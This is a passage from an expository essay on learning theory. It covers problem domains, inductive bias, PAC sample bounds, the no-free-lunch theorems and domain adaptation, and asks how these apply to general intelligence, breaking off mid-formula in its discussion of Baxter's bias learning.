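# Problem domains, inductive bias and the formal theory of general intelligence

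## What do "problem domain" and "inductive bias" mean in machine learning?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn their behaviour from data. To build a spam filter, for example, a programmer supplies thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and an algorithm finds a rule that fits them. Machine learning theory tries to explain when such a rule will also work on new messages, and it relies on two notions. The *problem domain* is the range of inputs the learner will meet, together with how often each one occurs. The *inductive bias* is whatever makes the learner prefer one rule to another when both fit the data equally well. Researchers developed both notions for narrow problems, where the inputs are already settled. It is far less clear whether the same notions can describe a general intelligence, roughly a system that copes with problems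 nobody specified in advance.

### Domains and tasks

The usual definitions of "domain" and "task" come from research on transfer learning, in which a program reuses what it learned on one problem when it faces another. Pan and Yang (2010), in *A Survey on Transfer Learning*, define a domain as a feature space X, the set of possible inputs, together with a probability distribution P(X) over those inputs. A task on that domain consists of a label space Y, the set of possible answers, and a target function f from inputs to answers. The learner cannot see f and has to estimate it from examples.

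The running example is document classification. Each document becomes a list of yes-or-no features, one per term, recording whether the term occurs in it. X is the set of all such lists, P(X) gives how common each one is, and f returns True or False according to whether a document belongs to some category. Two collections of documents belong to different domains if they are in different languages, because the features differ, or if they share a language but concentrate on different topics, because the distributions differ. The task can change while the domain stays the same, for instance when the learner has to sort the same documents into ten classes instead of two.

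In everyday speech a domain is a field of activity, such as chess or medicine, which can easily differ from a domain in the technical sense. Pan and Yang describe programs that use WiFi signal strength to locate someone inside a building. Signal strength drifts over time and varies between devices, so a model trained on data from one month or one phone may do worse in the next month or on another phone. Although this is all one field of activity, each change in the signal distribution technically creates a new domain. Conversely, a random sample of everything on a university's web server will include law, chemistry and canteen menus, but is technically a single domain. A program that does well across many fields may therefore still depend on one fixed distribution.

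(Where a learner acts as well as predicts, as in a game, an environment with a measure of success takes the place of the target function. Prediction is the simpler case, and it is enough to introduce the rest of the vocabulary.)

### Fitting the data and getting it right

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to a Pacific island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will be tasty. The newcomer tastes a sample of papayas and looks for a rule. Any candidate rule has a *training error*, the fraction of the tasted papayas that it gets wrong, and a *true error*, the probability that it is wrong about a new papaya from the same distribution. The learner can calculate only the training error. In practice, people estimate the true error with the *test error*, the fraction that the rule gets wrong in data held back from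 training.

A low training error is easy to get and doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. Suppose a rule repeats the earlier verdict on any papaya that exactly matches the colour and softness of one already tasted, and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its training error is zero. In Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example, papayas are spread evenly over a square of colour and softness values, and the tasty ones fill an inner square with half the area. The rule answers "tasty" at only finitely many points, so it misses practically all the tasty papayas and has a true error of 1/2. This is *overfitting*, which means performing well on the training data but poorly on new data. *Underfitting* is the opposite problem, where a rule is too simple to fit even the training data. If tasty papayas are the ones of medium softness, a rule with a single cut-off ("softer than this is tasty")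 will do badly on both the training data and new data.

The standard way to guard against overfitting is to fix a *hypothesis class* H, a set of functions, before looking at the data. The learner must choose a function from H, normally the one with the lowest training error. For the papayas, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David suggest rectangles, which classify a papaya as tasty if its colour lies within one range and its softness within another. A learner restricted to rectangles cannot memorise an arbitrary list of labelled papayas.

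Part of the learner's true error comes from the restriction to H, since even the best function in H may be some way off the truth. The rest comes from choosing among the functions in H using a limited sample, on which a bad function may do well. Enlarging H reduces the first part of the error and tends to increase the second. More data reduces only the second part, so it cannot make up for a class that contains no good function.

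### Inductive bias and priors

Settling on rectangles is a bias. In his 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, Tom Mitchell defined a bias as any basis, apart from agreement with the training examples, for choosing one generalisation over another. He argued that a learner without one cannot generalise at all. Suppose a learner admits every possible yes-or-no function, treats them all alike, and eliminates those that disagree with the examples. For any input not among the examples, each remaining function that returns "yes" is matched by another that returns "no" there and is identical everywhere else. The remaining functions therefore split evenly on every new input, however many examples the learner has seen, and it can only look up old answers. The no-free-lunch theorems generalise this observation. Mitchell concluded that researchers should make biases explicit and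 ask where good ones come from. His candidates included factual knowledge about the domain and a preference for simplicity.

A hypothesis class is an all-or-nothing bias, since a function is either in the class or out of it. Bayesian learners use a graded bias called a *prior*, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive. The learner then multiplies that probability by the probability of the data under the hypothesis, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Giving a function a prior of zero is the same as leaving it out of the class.

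An example from Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, shows how much work the prior does. An unknown function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner has seen it take 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Where does it take 0? The function f₁(x) = x gives 0. But consider

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19.

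The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so f₂ also fits the three observations perfectly, but it maps 0 to 9. Most people would bet on f₁. Suppose a Bayesian initially considers f₁ a thousand times more probable than f₂. The three observations leave that ratio unchanged, because both functions predicted them with certainty.

Insisting on a small hypothesis class does not settle which inductive bias to use, as Ebtekar and colleagues show. The straight lines a₁x + a₀ form a class of 19² = 361 functions, which contains f₁. The cubics of the form x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also form a class of 361, which contains f₂. Both classes are small enough to give the same protection against overfitting, but each underfits most samples of data from the other's function. The second class looks contrived, but that impression is itself a bias. Bayesian theory leaves the same gap. As Hutter points out in *Universal Learning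 Theory* (2011), Bayes' theorem provides a way to update beliefs but no way to choose the prior or the class of models.

### How many examples a bias saves

Biases can differ in strength, which can be measured by the number of examples a learner needs. *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the framework for doing this, now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. Valiant wanted a theory that would define what a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps, much as computability theory defines what a machine can calculate. "Approximately" means that the learner's answer has a true error of at most ε. "Probably" means that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ, since an unlucky sample can mislead any learner. The guarantee must hold for every target function in the class and every distribution over the inputs.

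For a finite class H that contains the target, and for a learner that always outputs some function with zero training error, it is enough to have m independent examples, where

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

Here |H| is the number of functions in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. Mitchell credits the result to David Haussler in his lecture slides *Computational Learning Theory*. In the proof, a function is bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that at least one agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

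A yes-or-no function of ten bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, each a string of ten 0s and 1s. If the learner knows that the target is a conjunction, such as "bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off", then each bit either must be on, must be off, or doesn't matter, so H has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 members. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 10 × (10.99 + 3.00), or 140 examples. *Chapter 7*, a set of lecture notes on Mitchell's textbook, gives the same figure.

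If we don't know that the target is a conjunction, it could be any function of ten bits. Such a function is a table with 1,024 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ of them.

| What the learner assumes | Functions in H | Examples that suffice (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target is a conjunction | 3¹⁰ = 59,049 | 140 |
| Nothing | 2¹⁰²⁴ | about 7,128 |

The second figure is seven times the number of possible inputs. After 7,128 draws from a uniform distribution, the learner will have missed about one entry in the whole table on average, so it has memorised the answers and has almost nothing left to generalise to. The bound can be a large overestimate, as *Chapter 7* warns, and it is here, since some 2,360 uniform draws already cover nine tenths of the table on average. But even a tighter bound would be far above 140. After 140 uniform draws, about 893 of the 1,024 inputs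 are still unseen, and Mitchell's tie applies to each of them, so the learner's true error is around 44%.

The logarithm in the bound makes learning from modest samples possible. One of Mitchell's examples is a program that predicts from six facts about the weather whether someone will enjoy a day's sport. Its class has 973 members, and the bound requires 99 examples for the same ε and δ. The class of ten-bit conjunctions is about sixty times as large but requires only 41 more examples.

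All this assumes that the target is in H. If it may not be, a similar argument gives m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²), which is about 700 examples for the ten-bit conjunctions. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only ensures that the true error of the learner's choice exceeds its training error by no more than 0.1, and the training error may itself be high. Both versions also assume that future inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples, though it can be any distribution and the learner need not know which.

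Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, measured bias with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which, unlike counting functions, works for infinite classes such as the papaya rectangles. The dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the class of intervals on a line, where points inside the interval are labelled "yes" and points outside are labelled "no". Intervals can produce all four labellings of two points. With three points, no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so the dimension is 2, even though there are infinitely many intervals. The lower the dimension, the stronger the bias and the fewer examples the learner needs.

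Haussler also found that a stronger bias may require more computing time. For a simple algorithm that learns conjunctions, the bound on the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of attributes. For a learner that always finds the shortest conjunction consistent with the data, the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number, which means far fewer examples when most attributes are irrelevant. But finding the shortest conjunction is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP, and Haussler settled for a fast approximation that needs slightly more data. Valiant had already noticed that if good ciphers exist, a learner cannot feasibly learn everything that small circuits compute, even though the number of examples needed, by the counting bound, is not unreasonably large. A good cipher is a function that is easy to compute but that no feasible procedure can reconstruct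 from examples, even examples the attacker chooses.

### Turing machines and computable functions

The bound can also apply to classes less specific than rectangles or conjunctions. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that can be written as C++ programs of at most 10⁹ bits. This class is finite, so the bound applies, and with ε = 0.1 it gives a sample size of roughly seven billion examples. That is a large sample, but the class assumes nothing about papayas. The next step is to drop the length limit and consider every function that any program could compute. Defining that set requires an account of computation that does not depend on C++ or any particular hardware.

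Alan Turing gave a formal definition of computation in 1936. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machine* entry describes it, a *Turing machine* has a tape of squares, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states. At each step it reads the symbol under the head, and a fixed table uses that symbol and the current state to determine which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine, starting with any input on its tape, eventually stops with the right output. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that these are all the functions anyone can calculate by a mechanical procedure. It has no proof, because "mechanical procedure" is an informal idea, but the other serious attempts at a definition have produced the same set of functions.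 Some Turing machines are *universal*, meaning that they can reproduce the behaviour of any other machine when given a description of it, much as an ordinary computer runs the programs installed on it.

Every function of ten bits is computable, since a machine can store the output for every input. When there are infinitely many possible inputs, some functions are not computable. The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H could always answer it. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text, and does the opposite. Run on its own text, D would stop exactly if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* entry, no computer that people could ever build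 would compute a function that no Turing machine computes. Other functions are computable in principle but not in practice, because they would need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

### Who supplies the domain and the bias?

In each example, a person made choices or supplied knowledge before learning began. Someone chose to record colour and softness and to try rectangles. Someone also knew that the ten-bit target was a conjunction, and without that knowledge the learner would have needed the whole table instead of 140 examples. PAC learning allows any distribution, but it assumes that the input space and hypothesis class have already been chosen. Ebtekar and colleagues object that classical theory depends on handcrafted biases that it cannot justify.

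This is hardly a drawback for an engineer with a particular problem, who usually knows something about it and can build that knowledge in. Hutter contrasts this case with machines that must work without human help, such as one exploring another planet, where no one can choose new features when the old ones stop being useful. A general intelligence should cope with domains that no one gave it. Either it has a bias that suits all of them, or it acquires a suitable bias as it goes along, or domains and biases are the wrong terms for describing it.

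## Can a learner succeed without assumptions about its problems?

Mitchell showed that a learner that treats all functions alike cannot generalise. The *no-free-lunch theorems* extend this result to every possible learner. In their best-known form, they state that no learner beats any other if we average performance uniformly over all possible target functions. The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the original versions in the 1990s. Their conditions need some explanation, but the core is a short counting argument.

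### The proof by counting

Ebtekar and colleagues give a simple version. Take functions from n possible inputs to k possible outputs, and suppose a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, where m is less than n. A function that agrees with these observations can still take any of k values at each of the n − m unseen inputs, so there are kⁿ⁻ᵐ such functions. If we fix the output at one unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions remain, whichever output we choose. Each possible output for that input therefore has an equal share, 1/k, of the functions that fit the data.

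The proof applies to any learner that relies only on the training data. The data are the same whichever consistent function is the target, so the learner gives the same answer in every case, and that answer is right for one in k of those functions. A sophisticated neural network therefore gets the same score here as a rule that gives one fixed answer to every input.

In the example of the unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, n and k are both 19, and the learner has seen that 4, 8 and 11 each map to themselves. That leaves 19¹⁶ possible functions, about 288 quintillion. Each of the 19 possible values for f(0) occurs in 19¹⁵ of them, about 15 quintillion. More data reduces these numbers, but each value's share stays at one in 19 for any input the learner hasn't seen. After 18 observations, only 19 functions remain, and each gives a different value for the last input.

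### Uniform priors and random hypotheses

A Bayesian who wants to avoid bias might give all 19¹⁹ functions the same prior probability. The observations eliminate the functions that disagree with them and leave the rest equally probable, so each possible value of f(0) still has probability 1/19. The uniform prior therefore amounts to certainty that the observed values have no bearing on the others.

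Proposing hypotheses and testing them doesn't help either, if the proposals are random. Suppose a statistician picks a random function that fits the three observations and checks it against three more inputs held back for testing. It passes with probability 1/19³, or 1 in 6,859. The statistician can keep picking until a function passes, but its values on the remaining 13 inputs are still random, so it gets each one right with probability 1/19. Held-out data gives good evidence when a hypothesis passes after few attempts, which is likely only if whoever proposes the hypotheses already has some idea which functions are likely to be right.

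Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a Bayesian supplies a bias all at once, as a prior, whereas an experimenter supplies it gradually by choosing what to test. The gradual approach suits human scientists, who often can't write down their beliefs as a prior. But it doesn't explain where good hypotheses come from, just as Bayes' theorem doesn't determine which prior to use.

### Two classes of 361 functions

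The learner could instead commit to a smaller class of functions. Here is what the three observations leave in each of four classes, with all arithmetic keeping only the remainder after division by 19:

| Class | Functions | Consistent with the data | Values they give for f(0) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All functions | 19¹⁹ | 19¹⁶ | every value, equally often |
| H₀: polynomials of degree at most 3 | 130,321 | 19 | every value, once each |
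| H₁: straight lines a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 0 |
| H₂: cubics x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ | 361 | 1 | 9 |

H₀ contains only a tiny fraction of all functions, yet it does not break the tie. Its 19 members consistent with the data are x + c(x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with c from 0 to 18. At 0 they take the values 9c, which cover all 19 possibilities. H₁ and H₂ do break the tie, but in different ways.

H₂ was tailored to the data. Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from f₂, the function they had built to pass through the three observations, and choosing a class after seeing the data removes the usual protection against overfitting. But if they had fixed H₂ before seeing the data, its fit would have been as impressive as that of H₁. In either class, two observations determine the function, and if the data were random, the third would match that function one time in 19.

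The symmetry between the classes is exact. We can replace each output y with z = y − x³ + 4x² without losing information, because x and z determine y. In terms of z, the members of H₂ are the straight lines, f₂ is −6x + 9, and the "simple" function f₁ is the cubic −x³ + 4x² + x. A learner that recorded z and preferred straight lines would choose f₂. Writing y in terms of z, as y = z + x³ − 4x², makes y look as odd a thing to record as z may look to us.

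The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same difficulty in the 1950s, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) recall in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Past data always contain several patterns, so advice to extend the pattern doesn't determine a prediction. Low degree is also an unreliable guide to simplicity. A function that equals 0 for inputs below 10 and equals 10 for all others is easy to describe, but it has ten zeros, so no polynomial of degree less than 10 can match it.

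### What Wolpert proved

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, treated a more general case, in which labels can be noisy and some inputs can be more common than others. For yes-or-no labels, Sterkenburg and Grünwald restate the theorem with these conditions:

- There are finitely or countably many possible inputs, and the examples are independent draws from any distribution over them.
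- The learner is a fixed rule that turns training data into predictions and has no other source of information.
- Only inputs outside the training set count towards its error.
- A wrong prediction costs one and a right prediction costs nothing.
- The average over targets is uniform. At each input, independently, the probability that the label is "yes" is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

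The expected error of every learner is then exactly 1/2, for any sample that leaves some inputs unseen.

Squared loss shows why the fourth condition matters. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability p for "yes", and the loss is the squared difference between p and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Under the uniform average, p = 1/2 always gives a loss of 1/4, while p = 1 gives an average loss of 1/2. Wolpert therefore accepts that under quadratic loss some learners do better than others even without assumptions about the target. But this kind of free lunch comes only from caution, since the best forecast is 1/2 whatever the data were.

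Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a companion result for optimisation, the search for a point where some cost function f is as low as possible. The algorithm picks a point, finds out its cost, and uses what it has found so far to pick the next. There are finitely many points and possible costs, the algorithm learns about f only by evaluating it, and repeat visits to a point don't count. Performance may depend only on the costs found, so running time is left out. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of evaluations m and any sequence of m costs d,

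Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all possible cost functions f.

Counting explains this result too. If the algorithm is deterministic, the costs it has found so far determine where it goes next. A sequence of m costs therefore fixes f at m particular points and leaves it free everywhere else. The number of functions that produce the sequence is the same for every algorithm, even though the points differ. Wolpert and Macready show that randomised algorithms obey the same equality. Averaged over all cost functions, an algorithm that moves towards higher costs therefore finds low costs as often as one that moves towards lower costs.

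Later work established how much uniformity the optimisation theorem needs, and Igel and Toussaint state the result in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Averaged over a finite set of functions, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the points always produces another function in the set. One such set consists of the functions with a single low point and the same higher value everywhere else. No search method has an advantage on this set, because visiting a high point gives no hint about which of the remaining points is low. But if neighbouring points have similar values, shuffling destroys the similarity and the theorem no longer applies. Igel and Toussaint add that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all sets of functions, and that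 the problem classes people care about are unlikely to be among them.

### Does the uniform average describe any world we live in?

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. His standard example is *cross-validation*, which chooses among several learners by testing each on data held back from its training. By the theorem, cross-validation is on average only as good as anti-cross-validation, which chooses the learner that did worst on those tests.

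The usual objection is that not all functions are equally likely in our world. If they were, the label of every unseen input would be a fair coin toss, whatever labels came before, and it would be strange if some learners did better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible.

An apparent contradiction with learning theory makes the objection more precise. Consider inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations equally common, and a learner that sees a million examples and picks the conjunction with the fewest training errors, a method called *empirical risk minimisation*. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that, for any target, its expected error exceeds that of the best function in the class H by at most √(ln|H| / 2m), where m is the number of examples. Here the bound is about half a percentage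 point. A learner that picks the conjunction with the most training errors comes equally close to the worst conjunction. The first learner therefore seems better, yet by Wolpert's theorem both have an average error of 1/2. (Excluding inputs already seen does not explain the discrepancy, because it changes the expected errors by less than one part in a million.) Both results hold because, under the uniform average, even the best and worst conjunctions have errors close to 1/2, so finding the best one gains almost nothing.

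*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that if the theorems' assumption were right, general learning and general intelligence would be futile, which contradicts our experience of a highly structured world.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that he never assumed that problems in the world are uniformly distributed. He uses the uniform average to compare algorithms, and concludes that an algorithm does well only if it is aligned with the actual distribution of problems. He adds that a non-uniform distribution isn't enough, because all algorithms also perform equally well when averaged over all possible distributions instead of all functions. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, answers that this still assumes uniformity, but over distributions instead of functions. For a yes-or-no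 event, averaging uniformly over every probability from 0 to 1 gives 1/2, which is the uniform distribution again.

Schurz seems right about the averaging, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that anyone who claims all learners are equivalent must give a reason for weighting the possibilities equally. But Wolpert's reply is still partly right. Knowing that the world has structure doesn't tell us which learner to use, since f₁ and f₂ are both structured. Wolpert and Macready argued in 1997 that to justify an algorithm, one has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. Saying that the world is simple doesn't help much more. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that we might take the success of machine learning as evidence that the world is simple, but then we cannot also use the world's simplicity to explain that success.

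### A version without averages

Sterkenburg and Grünwald recommend a weaker theorem that doesn't depend on an average. For any learner that relies on data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such learner does well. In the 19-value example, whatever the learner answers for f(0), some function consistent with the data has a different value there. If that function is the true one, the learner is wrong at 0, while a second learner that always outputs that function gets everything right.

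Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook gives a quantitative version of the no-free-lunch theorem. If a learner sees at most half as many examples as there are possible inputs, then for some target its expected error is at least 1/4, although another learner would make no errors on that target. The proof treats all inputs as equally likely, which is rare in real data. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) therefore proves a version for uneven distributions, using Rényi entropy to measure how spread out the inputs are. When the entropy is low, the textbook theorem no longer applies in its original form, but every learner still fails on some targets if the sample is small enough.

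These results depend on what counts as success. Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction* that free lunches may exist if the standard is low enough. For example, a learner that only memorises will eventually complete any finite table, so a universal learner exists if that is all success requires.

The weaker theorem also allows some learners to be strictly better than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe results by the philosopher Gordon Belot about predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. For some standards of success, every computable predictor has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and some others. By these standards no computable predictor is best, but some are better than others, which is hard to reconcile with the slogan that all algorithms are equivalent.

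### Learners that take a model as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald focus on the phrase "relies on data alone", and argue that many standard methods do not do this. Empirical risk minimisation needs a hypothesis class as well as data, and a Bayesian method needs a prior. The assumptions about the world are in the class or the prior, so it makes no sense to ask whether the method itself suits the world. But we can ask whether it makes good use of the class it is given. The bound above shows that empirical risk minimisation does, provided the class is small relative to the sample.

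Cross-validation can be defended in a similar way. In a simple form, a user trains 1,000 learners on half of 10,000 examples and picks the one that makes the fewest errors on the other half. Whatever the target, the chosen learner's expected error is at most 2.7 percentage points above that of the best of the 1,000. Anti-cross-validation, which picks the learner with the most errors, has an expected error at most 2.7 points below that of the worst.

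Wolpert objects that guarantees of this kind fix the target and average over the data sets it might produce, whereas a person using a learner knows the data but not the target. Turning such a guarantee into one about the observed data requires a prior over targets. This is correct as a point about probability, but its practical force is limited. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that where the guarantee is tight and the perverse learner still does better, every function in the class is close to random guessing. Anyone with reason to think that the class contains something useful therefore has reason to prefer the standard method.

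*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) describes the resulting justification as relative to a model and says that no model has an absolute justification, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. Any justification of the class will rest on earlier inferences, which have their own assumptions. Tracing these back leads to the problem of induction that David Hume posed in the eighteenth century: what entitles us to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones?

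The defence is much weaker for a general intelligence, which has no user to supply the model class. If it chooses its own classes from what it has observed, the whole system, including the part that chooses, is a fixed rule from data to predictions, and the theorems apply to it. The defence already fits deep learning poorly. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that large neural networks can represent practically any continuous function, so the class expresses almost no bias. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which tends to find particular kinds of solution among the many that fit the data perfectly. The method and the model are no longer separate, and the user has no explicit assumption to defend.

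### Room for one broad bias

The theorems imply that a learner cannot justify one prediction over another from the data alone. It must also favour some functions over others, but it can do so without excluding any.

Suppose a Bayesian in the 19-value example splits half the prior probability equally among the straight lines and spreads the other half evenly over all 19¹⁹ functions. The three observations have probability 1/361 under the first half and 1/6,859 under the second, so they favour the straight lines by 19 to 1. The probability that f(0) = 0 rises from 1/19 to about 95%. If the target is not a line, further observations shift the weight back to the second half. The learner always gives the data at least half the probability that the uniform prior would, so the bias does little harm when it is wrong.

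This doesn't contradict the theorem. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, 18 in 19 have a different value at 0 from the one the learner confidently predicts. If we count all functions equally, the learner is right no more often than a random guesser. But most of those functions are tables with no pattern. There are about 2 × 10²⁴ functions and only about 10¹² strings of fewer than 40 bits, so in any given language fewer than one function in a trillion has a description that short. A learner could do badly on nearly all functions and still do well on every one with a short description. Universal induction, the proposal to weight all programs by their length, relies on this possibility.

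A learner with a broad inductive bias still relies on assumptions about its problems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) makes this point about structural risk minimisation, a method that weights the hypotheses in a very large class instead of restricting the learner to a small one. The method's guarantees cover more targets, but they still depend on the class and its weights.

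The prediction in the 19-value example depends heavily on the prior weights. If the Bayesian divides the prior equally between H₁, H₂ and the set of all functions, 0 and 9 each have a probability of about 49% after the three observations. To prefer 0, the learner must start with more weight on H₁. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same counting argument applies to learning from past problems, so the success of straight lines in those problems does not by itself justify that choice.

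## Can a learner acquire its bias from experience, or carry it to a new domain?

If a learner needs a bias that its current data can't supply, it might get one from earlier experience. A spam filter that works for existing users should be a good starting point for a new user, and a learner that has solved a hundred related problems should solve the next one faster. In learning theory, the first case is *domain adaptation* and the second is *bias learning* or *meta-learning*. Both can be shown to work, given an assumption about how new problems relate to old ones.

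### Moving to a second domain

In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) consider a filter trained on the mail of existing users (the *source* domain, S) that must work for a new user (the *target* domain, T). The learner has plenty of labelled mail from the source but only unlabelled mail from the target. Their "domain" includes the labelling function, so it is what Pan and Yang call a domain and a task together.

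For every hypothesis h in the class H, they prove that

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ.

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the true errors of h in the source and target domains. The second term, ½d(S, T), is a distance between the two streams of mail. Any two filters in H disagree on some fraction of messages, and this fraction may change from source to target. The distance is the largest such change over all pairs of filters in H. The last term, λ, is the sum of the two errors of the *ideal joint hypothesis*, which is Ben-David and colleagues' name for the filter in H that makes this sum smallest.

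Suppose a filter misclassifies 5% of the existing users' mail, and the rate at which any two filters disagree differs by at most 10 percentage points between that mail and the new user's. Suppose also that the ideal joint hypothesis misclassifies 1% of the existing users' mail and 2% of the new user's. Then the filter misclassifies at most 5 + 10 + (1 + 2) = 18% of the new user's mail.

The proof compares h with the ideal joint hypothesis, h*. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d(S, T) more often in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound.

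A learner can estimate the distance without any labels from the target. It mixes unlabelled messages from both domains and trains a classifier to tell which domain each came from. The more errors the best classifier makes, the closer the domains are. (The classifier must come from the class whose members each mark the messages on which two filters in H disagree, and the full theorem adds a term for sampling error.) A distance based on the probabilities of every possible set of messages can't be estimated accurately from any finite sample for arbitrary distributions, and it would also count differences that don't affect any filter in H.

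The learner can't estimate λ in this way, because λ depends on the target domain's labels. Ben-David and colleagues think λ will usually be small where people attempt adaptation, as in spam filtering, where users mostly agree about what is spam. This is a reasonable assumption about the new domain, but the learner did not get it from the old one.

### When similar domains mislead

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that, without further assumptions, no learner can avoid these terms, even by making better use of the unlabelled target data.

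In one of their constructions, 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line are numbered in order. The source contains only the odd-numbered points and the target only the even-numbered ones. The hypotheses are thresholds, which output 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains almost equal numbers of odd and even points, so the distance term is only 0.001. But every odd point has the label 0 and every even point has the label 1, so a threshold that makes no errors in the source is wrong about every point in the target, and λ is 1.

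Much work on adaptation assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that how common each input is may change but its label stays the same. The assumption holds trivially here, because no point occurs in both domains, but it doesn't help the learner. If the even points all had the label 0 instead, the learner would receive the same data. Whatever it answers, its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one of them it does no better than tossing a coin. This is the no-free-lunch argument again, applied to a whole domain instead of a single unseen input.

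A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ aren't enough either, if the distance is large. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with the label 0 between 0.85 and 0.95 and the label 1 everywhere else. The target inputs all lie between 0.95 and 1. The best threshold for the source has its cut-off at 0.85 and is wrong only about the top 5% of inputs, which are precisely the target. A popular remedy is to reweight the source examples so that they resemble the target inputs. If the target labels are 1, as in the source, reweighting reduces the target error from 100% to practically zero. If the target labels are 0, it raises the error from zero to practically 100%. The learner has the same data in both cases, and in both cases some threshold does well in both domains. (The second case breaks covariate shift as it stands. Ben-David and colleagues repair this by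 placing source and target on alternate points in the top stretch.)

A small distance and a small λ are together sufficient, and the covariate shift assumption is then redundant. Even when adaptation is possible, it can require many examples. Ben-David and Urner find in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related, the total number of examples required grows without limit as the domain gets larger, although most of them can be unlabelled. Deep learning researchers have tried training networks to find features that look the same in both domains. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which such features and a small source error still don't guarantee success in the target. This may be because two domains can look alike while their labels have nothing in common, as in the example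 of the odd and even points.

Some labelled examples from the target would help. Ben-David and colleagues let the learner minimise a weighted error, with weight α on the target and 1 − α on the source. The weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d(S, T) + λ). As α approaches 1, the learner depends less and less on the domains being related, but only because it is learning the target from the target's own data.

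### Learning a hypothesis class from many tasks

Domain adaptation takes the class H as given. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2011, first published in 2000) asks how a learner could find a good class for itself. His learner works in an *environment* of related tasks, such as recognising different handwritten characters. Removing small rotations and shifts from the image helps with every character, so this bias is worth learning once and reusing.

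The environment is a probability distribution Q over tasks. The learner draws n tasks from Q and receives m examples of each. It also has a family of hypothesis classes, and it picks the class H that allows the lowest training error on average over the n tasks. What it wants is a low value of er_Q(H), the error of the best function in H on a new task from Q, averaged over all the tasks Q might produce. Baxter proves that with probability at least 1 − δ, er_Q(H) exceeds the average training error by at most ε for every H in the family, provided that

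n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ) and m ≥ (256/(nε²)) ln(8C₂/δ),

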